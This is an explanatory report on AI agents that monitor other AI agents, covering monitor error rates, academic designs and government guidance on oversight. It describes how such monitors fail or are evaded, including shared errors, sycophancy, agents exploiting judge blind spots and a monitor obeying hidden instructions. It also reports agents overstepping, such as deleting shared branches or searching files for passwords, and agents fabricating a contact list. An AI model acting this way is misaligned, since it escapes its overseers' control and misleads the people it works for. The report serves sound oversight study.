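# AI agents that monitor other AI agents: how the approach works and how it fails

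## What it means for AI agents to monitor other agents

Meta-governance is the use of specialised AI agents to monitor, and sometimes stop, other AI agents. The practice is new. According to IT Brew's *guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), the research firm Gartner estimated in early 2026 that it made up less than 1% of business spending on AI agents, and expected that share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028. Singapore's government lists it among the ways a company can monitor its agents.

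*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions to complete it, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it goes. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task, plans a step and calls a tool, for example to query a database, send an email, run a command on a computer or make a bank transfer. The result is added to the model's input, the model picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or gives up.

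Companies run several kinds of AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, mentions help-desk agents that reset passwords, coding agents that edit files and run commands, personal agents that work in the background across a company's office software, and orchestrators that hand out work to other agents. An orchestrator directs other agents to get the work done, while a monitor judges what a working agent does.

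How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal). An agent with read-only access to a database cannot corrupt the data, however badly it reasons, but an agent that can pay bills could send money to the wrong account.

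### One invoice, from proposal to payment

For example, an agent might pay suppliers for a mid-sized company. An invoice for $8,400 arrives by email from a cleaning contractor. The working agent finds the contractor in the supplier register, matches the invoice to an order and, before any money moves, proposes paying $8,400 to the account printed on the invoice.

The proposal goes to the monitor, a second model that only judges proposals. The monitor compares the payment with the instructions that staff gave the agent and with one or more evidence sources, which are independent records such as the supplier register. It then returns a verdict of allow, block, or refer to a person. The gateway, ordinary software that holds the bank credentials, acts on the verdict. It sends the payment, refuses it, or puts it in a queue where a human reviewer reads a short summary and decides. The working agent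 can propose payments but never has the power to make them.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company should consider requiring human approval. It also describes a looser setup in which only payments above a set amount go to a person. Under the looser setup, a $40 invoice might need only the monitor's approval, while a person would always review one for $84,000.

The monitor's verdict can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a bad action that the monitor allows, such as paying the invoice after a fraudster has replaced the contractor's account number with someone else's. A false alarm is a good action that the monitor blocks, such as paying the contractor after they really have changed banks and confirmed it by phone, but nobody has updated the register. The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the monitor allows, while the false-alarm rate is the share of good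 actions that it blocks, so the two rates have different denominators.

A real monitor gives a sense of the sizes. Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and by default it used to ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that takes over the user's part. Harmless steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the check. Everything else goes to a classifier, here a language model with instructions to decide whether to block. When it blocks, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually looks for another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the human. (Strictly speaking this monitor is a model and not an agent, since it has no tools of its own. The logic is the same.)

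On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the monitor blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let through about nine (17%), though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. As an illustration, if the same rates applied to 10,000 invoices in the accounts department, 20 of them bad, the monitor would hold up about 40 good invoices and let three or four bad ones through.

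### Why not people, or fixed rules?

The usual argument for using agents as monitors starts from how fast agents act. Joshi and Shukla, in *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, note that an agent in financial trading or medical diagnosis may make thousands of decisions a minute, so human reviewers end up checking only a sample or learning of harm after it has happened. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and IMDA make the same point, and *Regulating AI Agents* adds that agents are even harder to follow because they interact with one another and with subagents.

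Agents are widely said to work faster than humans, but few people have measured this. *The Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) timed an agent and human engineers on the same job, writing a script to analyse network traffic. The agent took 68 seconds and the humans a little over ten minutes. Drafting the code took about as long for both, 17 seconds for the agent and 15 for the humans, who used a language model. The first check of the code took the agent 8 seconds and the humans five minutes. This is only one script, but it suggests that review is the bottleneck. Agents are not always faster, though. In a companion exercise, an agent trying to break into a vulnerable web application used two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and found no working attack until it got more structured prompts.

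Joshi and Shukla also offer a more mathematical version of the argument. Ten yes-or-no choices already make 1,024 possible paths, they write, so an agent's options grow exponentially while human capacity to monitor grows only linearly. This is a good argument about testing an agent in advance but a poor one about monitoring, because a monitor only has to review the path the agent took, which has ten steps.

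The speed of an AI monitor matters only when there are thousands of actions to check or when an hour's delay would be expensive. A company that pays forty invoices a day doesn't need that speed, because a clerk can check every one.

The volume of material to review is a separate difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced it when investigating the Hugging Face incident, a hack that involved a swarm of AI agents. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and a message board of about 1.2 million file fragments. Even if they averaged only a million tokens each, the transcripts alone would take one person roughly thirty years to read full time. METR's small team gave the job to AI and spent about $400,000 on it. Hall and Thompson write that the team still had doubts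 at the end about whether its AI had reported accurately on the agents.

Agents act too quickly and too often for a person to check every step, but that alone does not require a language model as the monitor. A rule engine, which applies fixed rules and does not interpret free text, is fast, consistent and cheap to run. It would catch the altered invoice without AI by comparing two account numbers and rejecting the invoice if they differ. It would also catch duplicates and amounts over a limit. But it could not tell whether "additional deep clean, as discussed" refers to anything that anyone discussed.

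Anthropic's log of past incidents includes cases where an agent may have done more than the user authorised. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a parallel copy of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may only have meant the ones on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A rule against deleting shared branches would have blocked the first command, but it would also block users who did want shared branches deleted. Whether the command does harm depends on what the user authorised, which is expressed in an English sentence. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that the significance of a step also depends on the steps before it.

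The usefulness of a model-based monitor depends on the task. IMDA suggests using fixed rules rather than prompt instructions, especially for higher-risk actions, and considers model-based checks most useful where the risk is hard to define in rules. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits. For work as regular as payroll, adding a language model to check the agent would catch little that these limits miss.

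The best-supported argument for AI monitors is that human reviewers don't stay attentive, even if a company accepts the delay of human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the total blocked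 from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer may well read a command more carefully when it targets her own production database. But even three times 13.6% would be a weak safeguard. The problem may lie partly in how approval is requested, since the same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval. People seem to scrutinise substantial proposals but click through small ones after they have seen many of them.

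Instead of using an AI monitor, a company can give its agents less to do. Dayos, an automation firm in another of IMDA's case studies, keeps its agent away from about a tenth of its IT tickets, including security changes and production deployments. The drawback is that the agent does less work. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that heavy oversight can also undermine the autonomy that made agents attractive.

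### The same kind of model on both sides

Language models make mistakes, misread instructions and fall for tricks, so a monitor built from one needs watching for the same reasons as the agent it monitors. The monitor and the agent may also go wrong on the same cases, which is called a shared error, and in those cases the monitor's check is worth very little.

The worry has proved real in Claude Code's auto mode. The monitor that Anthropic described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was checking a Claude agent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but had misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code), and the monitor took this as consent to something far more drastic, as the agent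 had just done.

This objection weakens the case for AI monitors but does not defeat it. The monitor's task is different and in some ways easier, because it judges one finished proposal and does not have to carry out the work itself. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the record before the monitor reads it, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the monitor. And a check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands catches a great deal even if the monitor and the agent are similar. Researchers would have to measure how much this similarity weakens the monitor.

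### How the idea took shape

Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (June 2025) described three types of "guardian agents": reviewers, which check what an AI system produces; monitors, which track what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions in progress. The need for such agents was still limited, since only 4% of the 147 technology executives Gartner had polled in May had deployed more than a dozen agents.

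Two months later, Zhang and colleagues, researchers mostly at Chinese universities, put forward an academic proposal called "Agent for Agent". Drawing on the constitutional idea of independent regulators that check other powers, they propose "governance agents" that would regulate task agents from the start of a task, through each decision, to the feedback at the end. The practical part of the paper is narrower. It describes a pipeline for telling agents apart from humans online, which collects logs of both, learns the differences, turns them into rules, and writes a report that a person can read. The case study, which supplied the timings above, compares people with agents and does not test a governance agent.

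The paper by Zhang and colleagues also relies on the questionable assumption that agents follow fully traceable decision paths and deviate from them only because of program errors or noise. If that were true, monitoring would be fairly easy. IMDA, writing nine months later, calls agent behaviour inherently stochastic and warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

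The most detailed designs come from Himanshu Joshi, Shivani Shukla and their co-authors, in papers for three conferences in 2026. The paper by Joshi and Shukla alone, for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, places governance agents inside the system, next to the agents that do the work. They can prevent an action, ask a person about an ambiguous one, or shut the operation down. There are seven categories:

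- alignment monitors, which check that the system still pursues the goals people set for it
- safety constraint enforcers, which hold hard limits whatever the benefit to the task
- security auditors, which search for vulnerabilities
- fairness auditors, which look for discriminatory patterns in decisions
- transparency agents, which generate explanations and point out reasoning too opaque to go without human review
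- iteration guardians, which track whether the work deteriorates over repeated rounds of revision
- meta-governance coordinators, which settle conflicts between the other six and decide when to call in a person

In the invoice example, a safety constraint enforcer would apply the payment limit. A fairness auditor would find nothing to flag in a single payment, but over a year of payments it might detect that small suppliers always wait longest to be paid.

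The coordinator is where the mathematics comes in. Joshi and Shukla represent the state of a system as a list of scores, x, for security, efficiency, functionality and so on, and describe how it changes with the equation

dx = μ(x, π) dt + σ(x, π) dW

Here μ is the steady drift of the scores under a governance strategy π, and the second term adds random noise. Near an equilibrium, the drift is roughly a matrix multiplied by x, and each off-diagonal entry gives the effect of one objective on another. A negative entry means that a gain in one objective reduces the other. In the coding experiments, more functionality came with less security (−0.09) and less efficiency (−0.17). The coordinator's job is to estimate these numbers while the system runs and to shift attention towards whichever objective is declining as others improve.

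The idea is appealing, but its details are not very consistent. Joshi and Shukla write that efficiency gains degrade security, yet the entry for that effect in their matrix is zero. The alarm rule for iteration guardians has a more practical flaw. It calls for human review when the number of vulnerabilities rises by more than 15% from one round to the next, a threshold they link to an observed rise of 37.6% over five rounds. Spread evenly, that rise is about 6.6% a round, so code that worsened steadily at the observed rate would never set off the alarm.

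They report fewer safety incidents in three company deployments. They also concede that the robustness of the governance agents under attack "remains understudied", including whether working agents might learn to evade them. This is a large gap because the design's purpose is to catch misbehaviour.

In this paper "meta-governance" refers only to the coordinating category. The other two papers, which add Sunita Kumari and Manas Joshi as co-authors, use the word for the whole practice. *Meta-Governance Architectures for Multi-Agent System Safety, Alignment, Governance, and Security*, by Joshi, Shukla and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduces it as the use of specialised agents to monitor and control fleets of working agents, because an attack can spread from agent to agent faster than people can respond. *Meta-Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (Joshi, Shukla and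 colleagues, 2026), written for the information-systems conference AMCIS, presents a platform with sixteen governance agents grouped under safety, alignment, governance and security. The platform relies on "policy-as-code", meaning that a company's policies are written as rules a computer can execute. At least part of this design is therefore closer to a rule engine than the word "agents" suggests, which may be a strength given the limits of language models.

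### Other names, and other meanings

Outside these papers, few people use the term "meta-governance". The term gaining commercial use is "guardian agents", which Microsoft adopted in October 2026 for controls that can reduce an agent's permissions, block its operations or require human approval, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* that the idea behind these controls is to treat an AI agent as a possible insider threat, much as a security department treats an employee with access to sensitive systems. IMDA writes "agents monitoring other agents". A workshop at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, prefers "meta-agents", a broader term that also covers systems that build and improve other agents.

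The word meta-governance has other uses. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies it to collective oversight of markets in which agents negotiate licences for creative works, where the concern is a distorted market rather than a single bad action. Gartner uses "metagovernance" for controls on the guardian agents themselves, such as real-time monitoring and logs that nobody can alter, whereas the AMCIS paper uses the word for the agents that do the monitoring.

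Gartner's usage is closer to the original one in political science, where metagovernance means governing governance arrangements and doesn't involve machines. Much public business runs through partnerships, markets and networks that no ministry directly commands, and someone has to decide who takes part in them, what rules they follow and when the state steps in. A government practises metagovernance when it sets up regional health boards, chooses their members and keeps the right to dissolve them, even if it never treats a patient or approves a budget line.

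## What government frameworks recommend

Governments recommend monitoring AI agents much more firmly than they recommend using AI to do it. Singapore's framework lists AI monitors as one option for companies to consider. A joint guide by six cyber security agencies, including American and British ones, recommends using a second agent to check tasks before the first carries them out. Australia and Canada expect their own departments to keep monitoring their agents, but don't specify whether a person, a rule engine or another AI should do this. None of these documents is law. Only a report commissioned by the Australian government warns plainly that an AI evaluator may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

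### One option among several in Singapore

Singapore's framework is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched version 1.0 at Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance, and Conventus Law, a legal news site, classes it as non-binding, so it does not legally oblige companies to use an AI monitor. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after more than 60 companies sent feedback.

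Both versions mention AI monitors in the same two places. In its advice on human oversight, IMDA says automated monitoring should complement human reviewers. Its suggestions include alerts for certain logged events, statistical methods that pick out unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. In its advice on running a live system, IMDA lists the same three methods as ways of defining alerts. The single sentence on AI monitors there suggests designing agents that watch others in real time, "flagging any anomalies or inconsistencies".

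A monitor that only flags problems is weaker than the one in the invoice example, which can block actions. If a flag-only monitor detected a change in the contractor's account number, it would raise an alert, but the company would need a separate rule for whether to hold the payment. Without that rule, the money could be gone before anyone read the alert. IMDA asks companies to decide on an intervention for each type of alert, with human review in proportion to the risk, and says that some alerts may justify halting the agent until a person has reviewed the situation.

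The wording is permissive in both versions. In January IMDA wrote that organisations "can consider approaches such as" these, and in May that they "can consider implementing these practices", which is at most a small step towards a recommendation. The sentence on AI monitors did not change, but Version 1.5 adds that some human review is useful for catching behaviour nobody foresaw, that nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures, and that the system should deny an action by default when the approval process breaks down. IMDA's examples of a breakdown are a human supervisor who can't be reached and a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. A crashed AI monitor would clearly be another, and under the same rule the gateway would hold every payment until the monitor was running again.

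IMDA also discusses using AI to evaluate agents before they go live. It suggests deterministic tests for structured steps, such as whether the agent called the right tool, and a language model or a person to judge the agent's reasoning. The whole run also needs to be assessed, and in January IMDA noted that "current industry solutions" include using language models or agents for this. In May it added the condition "while incorporating human-in-the-loop review" to the same sentence.

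The new clause is the clearest change in Singapore's position on AI that checks AI, though IMDA doesn't explain it or say how much review is enough. The clause makes sense because an evaluator's mistake in testing can do more harm than a monitor's mistake in operation. If an evaluator wrongly passes a faulty agent, the fault affects every payment that follows, rather than the single payment lost when a monitor wrongly allows an invoice.

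One case study in version 1.5 describes an agent that Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean compliance firm, built to fill in security questionnaires. A language model judges whether each answer addresses the question, agrees with the documents the agent retrieved, and avoids unsupported claims. A separate check scores the answer numerically. The agent revises its answer until it passes both checks, but the software ends the run after three unsuccessful rounds. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, the system cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but the case study gives no error rates for the judging model.

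Cyber Sierra's agent also drew on some stored documents that had expired, a problem such a judge could not catch. A judge that compares an answer with the retrieved documents will approve an answer that faithfully repeats an expired policy. Cyber Sierra instead organised the documents so that the agent only receives current versions.

Ant International, a payments company, uses separate calls to other language models to cross-check its agents' work. It also checks the format of the response and whether the original task can be reconstructed from the output. Dayos, which contributed to the framework, is more cautious. It withholds some IT tickets from its agent, and says that safeguards such as "multi-agent verification" would have to improve and be proven in real environments before it handed them over. So Dayos considers agents checking agents too immature for its riskiest work, which fits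 IMDA's general preference for fixed rules there.

IMDA does not warn that a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, or advise using a different model for the monitor. Version 1.5 warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. It also warns that agents may collude, for example when the pricing agents of rival companies settle on higher prices. But it doesn't apply either concern to monitoring agents. Its closest advice is a general rule that companies should add more monitoring or human review where a limit on an agent is non-deterministic or unreliable. An AI monitor is itself non-deterministic, so the rule could be read to cover it, but a company could also run the same model twice and believe it had followed the rule.

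### A second agent that checks the first

The most explicit endorsement of AI monitors is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners: CISA, the US cyber security agency; the US National Security Agency; and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guide, which CISA announced on 1 May, advises government, critical infrastructure and industry. For general reading, it refers to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary text that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2023, before the spread of agents.

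The six agencies are stricter than Singapore. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent that pays suppliers may already exceed those limits. Their advice on AI monitors is therefore about extra protection for fairly modest uses.

The agencies recommend AI monitors in three forms. The most straightforward is in their advice on deployment: "Deploy a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution". Unlike Singapore's flagging agent, this one checks the task before any work begins. However, a task like "Pay this month's supplier invoices" complies with any sensible policy, and a fraudster's account number would appear only later, in one of the steps. A check of the task alone would miss it, so the advice is much more useful if the second agent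 also checks the individual actions.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions require a consensus of several agents plus a person's approval. Paying the cleaning contractor's $8,400 might then require two or three agents to agree, and an $84,000 invoice would also require a signature from the finance department. The agencies do not define moderate or high stakes, or say how many agents make a consensus. This advice is easy to overlook because it appears in a list about managing third-party components.

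The third form is mutual checking, in which redundant agents validate each other's outputs and no agent has monitoring as its only job. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. This is a general call for monitoring, since those systems could be AI or ordinary software. Comparing reports with logs may be more reliable, though. If an agent reports paying one invoice and the bank log shows two payments, ordinary software can find the discrepancy without interpreting anything.

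The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs human approval. In the invoice example, the monitor could still refer doubtful payments to the finance department, but the company would have to decide in advance which cases always go there, such as payments over $10,000 and changes of bank account. Otherwise, if the monitor mistook a fraudulent payment for a routine one, the payment would skip the human review that might have caught the fraud.

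The guide is only partly helpful on shared weaknesses. The agencies point out that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models inside them, and that a single compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" to spread false information. They advise regularly testing whether agents can get past safeguards, including monitors. These warnings are mostly about attackers. The agencies don't mention that, even without an attack, two agents may approve the same bad invoice because they run on the same model. They ask for "independent" monitoring systems without explaining whether that means a different model, a different supplier or different data.

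Requiring several agents to approve an action also has a drawback that the agencies don't mention. In one of their scenarios, a group of agents handles a job such as approving payments, and something goes wrong. Nobody can tell which agent or design choice was responsible, because each agent made only a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. Adding two or three approving agents makes the chain of decisions longer. The unified audit log that the agencies recommend elsewhere would help trace the error, but someone would still have to be responsible for a payment that three agents approved.

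### Duties to monitor, with the method left open

Australia's rules for its own agencies sound stronger because they use the word "must". They are in the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June. Agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and the system as a whole. They should also set up a "control tower", a central layer that monitors and manages all the agents an organisation runs. It may collect data in real time, trace errors, show each agent's state on a dashboard and automate some incident responses.

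None of this mentions AI monitors. A control tower could include one, or it could be charts with fixed alarms that a person watches.

"Must" is also weaker here than a legal duty, because it marks what an agency has to do to meet the standard. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the addendum best practice guidance and expects agencies that use agents to apply it together with the main AI technical standard. When that main standard came out, agencies were "encouraged" to begin applying it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*.

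An Australian agency could not rely on an AI monitor alone, because human oversight is also mandatory. The Digital Transformation Agency accepts either a human in the loop, who approves steps along the way, or a human on the loop, who watches the agents run by themselves and steps in when necessary. An AI monitor would suit the second arrangement well, since it could show the person where to look.

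The addendum comes closest to recommending an AI overseer in its advice on orchestration. It says agencies should have an orchestration layer or an orchestration agent that "oversees the entire agentic system", assigns tasks and monitors how the agents interact. This orchestrator is not an independent monitor, because it checks the agents against its own reading of the task. If it takes "pay all open invoices" to include the ones in dispute, it assigns the wrong task, sees the agents carry it out as instructed, and finds nothing to report.

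The Digital Transformation Agency's advice on testing agents for robustness has a similar problem. It includes letting agents evaluate their own output in a "secondary reasoning stage". This can catch slips, such as a wrong total or a missing field. But the model that misread the contractor's invoice would then review its own reading, and it is probably the monitor most likely to share the agent's errors. The addendum does not warn about this.

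Australian government guidance also gives mixed advice on whether checks should overlap. The guidance on monitoring suggests dividing responsibilities so that duties don't overlap, while the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on design requires fail-safes and gives redundant checks as an example. The six cyber agencies, one of them Australian, want overlapping layers of security. The two aims are compatible if each check has one owner but several checks can cover the same action. An agency that took the monitoring guidance literally might remove a second check that would have caught what the first one missed.

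The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says federal departments must monitor an agent's security and accuracy to find out whether they can trust it. Even an agent that has performed consistently needs "ongoing monitoring (and oversight of that monitoring)". Singapore's framework lacks this principle that somebody has to check that the monitoring works. The Canadian guide does not say who or what should do the monitoring or the oversight.

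The guide also asks departments to plan for tired reviewers and to set up "scalable oversight mechanisms" that stay effective as departments use more agents. AI researchers often use "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people supervise AI, but the guide doesn't define the term. It leaves room for AI monitors without endorsing them, since a department could reasonably respond with a larger team or spot checks instead.

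If a department did use an AI monitor, it would make sense to apply most of the guide's rules for agents to the monitor too. It would need its own identity, narrow permissions, a named person accountable for it, a log it cannot alter and an off switch outside its control. The guide tells departments to design for when an agent, a tool or a password is compromised, and in one of its two case studies, a "monitoring agent" that scans documents obeys instructions hidden in them.

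The guide also suggests that departments occasionally have human experts do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. The stated purpose is to see whether the staff or the agent needs retraining, but the comparison would also help catch errors that the agent and its monitor share. A clerk who processes fifty invoices from the original paperwork doesn't start from the agent's answer or the monitor's verdict, so the comparison would reveal a line that both had misread.

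Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article neither mentions AI monitors nor forbids them. A monitor that sorts through thousands of actions and shows a person the twenty that look wrong could well be part of effective oversight, but a system that only another AI could stop would not comply.

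High-risk uses under the Act include recruitment and credit scoring, so Article 14 would cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that pays cleaning contractors. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so a company has to check which date now applies.

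### The warning about evaluators that agree too easily

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the clearest warning about AI monitors, but it has the least official weight of the texts covered here. Australia's industry department paid Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to write it, and published it on 10 August 2026 with a notice that it commits the government to nothing. The researchers also say they make no policy recommendations.

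*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "evaluator false consensus" for a problem with language models that judge other agents' behaviour. It explains that such a judge loses its value if its errors correlate with those of the system it evaluates, or if it is sycophantic towards that system.

Correlated errors can occur without any contact between the models. The working agent takes "additional deep clean, as discussed" as proof that somebody ordered the extra work, a monitor built on the same model makes the same mistake, and the company treats the two approvals as independent confirmation. Sycophancy requires contact, because it is a response to the agent's explanation. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, so a monitor that reads a confident explanation may approve a payment it would otherwise have objected to. In Claude Code, Anthropic removes the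 agent's explanations, which protects against sycophancy but not against correlated errors.

The evidence for correlated errors comes from a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study tested models answering questions and did not measure any monitor's miss rate. A study by Barrak is closer to monitoring, because it tested a chain of agents in which one planned, one executed and one criticised. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors.

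*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that rewarding an agent for satisfying a judge can make the problem worse, because the agent may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, a behavior researchers call specification gaming. The paper proposes keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal.

This is in tension with Singapore's advice. Version 1.5 advises companies to feed what they learn from monitoring back into training datasets and evaluations. A company can follow both texts if it is careful about what it feeds back. For example, if the monitor finds that the agent keeps paying duplicate invoices, the company can add a duplicate check to the gateway and include some duplicates in its next test. It should avoid training the agent on whatever the monitor approved. Most companies rent their models and never train them, but rewriting an agent's instructions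 until the monitor stops flagging problems carries a milder version of the same risk.

As its main protection, the report advises companies to find out which of their agents share a base model, training data or instructions, and to consider diversifying, especially where a language model does the evaluating. Its other remedies, for groups of agents that discuss and vote, include adding an agent that argues the opposite case, shortening the history that the agents read, and hiding the others' answers from each agent until it has given its own. Hiding answers is easy to adapt to a monitor, which can reach a verdict before it sees the monitored agent's reasons.

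Variety among models has limits, as an incident in the report illustrates. In 2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, where AI agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, another company's model, was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents were organising an event together, and none had the job of checking the others' claims, so the case is weak evidence against using a dedicated monitor from a different developer. But it suggests that such a monitor needs a source of evidence that the agents cannot write to.

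The researchers suggest a separate model as one way to flag implausible results when one agent passes its work to the next, and they do not conclude that companies should avoid AI monitors. The official texts do not require the models to be separate. A company could fully follow Singapore's framework and the six agencies' guide while running the working agent, the monitor and every approving agent on one model.

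### The texts side by side

In the table, "explicit" means that a text mentions AI agents or models as monitors, and "general" means that it calls for monitoring or oversight without specifying AI as the monitor.

| Text | Legal force | On AI monitors | Warns of shared weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 (Singapore) | Voluntary guidance for organisations | Explicit: one option for raising alerts; AI evaluators in testing, with human review | No |
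| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | Advice to government, critical infrastructure and industry | Explicit: a second agent validates tasks; several agents approve, plus a person at high stakes | Partly: attacks on trust and consensus |
| Digital Transformation Agency (Australia) | Best-practice standard for federal agencies | General: continuous monitoring a "must", control tower a "should" | No |
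| Government of Canada | Guidance for federal departments | General: ongoing monitoring, and oversight of it | No, but includes a misled monitoring agent |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law for high-risk systems | General: people must be able to oversee and stop the system | No |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Australia) | None: commissioned analysis | Explicit: a separate model can flag implausible results | Yes: evaluator false consensus |

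## What the monitor sees and what it may do

None of the official texts describes a monitor in enough detail to build one. A company still has to decide which checks need a language model, what the monitor reads, when it checks, what it may do about a bad action, and what happens when it stops working.

### Rules first, models where rules run out

If a company tells its agent "never change a supplier's bank details", the instruction works only if the agent follows it. IMDA suggests taking the tool away or making it read-only, so that the agent cannot make the change. If steps have to happen in a set order, the software should enforce that order. IMDA adds that instructions tend to differ between users, while a rule built into the system applies to everyone. For these reasons, it prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions. It gives detecting harmful content as an example of a job for a model,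 because such content takes too many forms to define in advance.

Simple rules can make a surprisingly capable monitor. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes a system that builds data pipelines, which are programs that clean, combine and summarise tables. Two "meta-agents" plan the pipeline and design its steps, working agents write and run the code, and a third meta-agent, the Monitor, checks the result of every step. Despite the name, this Monitor is a rule engine and never calls a language model. It compares a few measurements with fixed thresholds:

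| Measurement | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Times the agent has revised its code | 2 | 4 |
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | none |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points | none |
| Running time of one agent | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Share of the budget spent | 80% | 100% |

It then issues one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. In Khurana's timings, monitoring took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of tasks that lasted 16 to 37 seconds.

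One error the rule is certain to detect is a faulty join that pairs every row of one table with every row of another. If an agent joins 1,000 invoices to 500 suppliers this way, it gets 500,000 rows under sensible column names. Khurana argues that no language model examining its own output would detect the error. That is probably too strong, since a model that also received the row counts might well detect it.

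The rule can also flag intended changes, though. A correct step that condenses 1,200 invoices into 12 monthly totals loses 99% of the rows, which is past the critical threshold. Khurana set the thresholds using 30 trial tasks, and describes the 30% warning threshold as a compromise between catching faulty filters and tolerating legitimate summaries. The rule can also miss a wrong answer that has the right number of rows. If the agent adds up the invoices before tax when the user wanted after-tax totals, the result still has 12 rows, and Khurana's system relies on other checks to find the mistake.

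Most monitoring systems therefore run the rules first and send the model only what the rules can't settle. But an overly broad rule can let dangerous actions through without the model checking them. For example, many Claude Code users had pre-approved every command that begins with "python", which starts a program that can do almost anything. Anthropic's software now ignores such broad rules while its monitor is on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and reports the same habit among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

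### What the monitor reads

The agent's final output, such as "38 invoices paid, total $61,200", takes the least work to read. It shows whether the result looks right but not how the agent got there. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that couldn't log in to a system began searching the computer's files for other passwords. If it had found one and finished the job, the final output would have looked fine.

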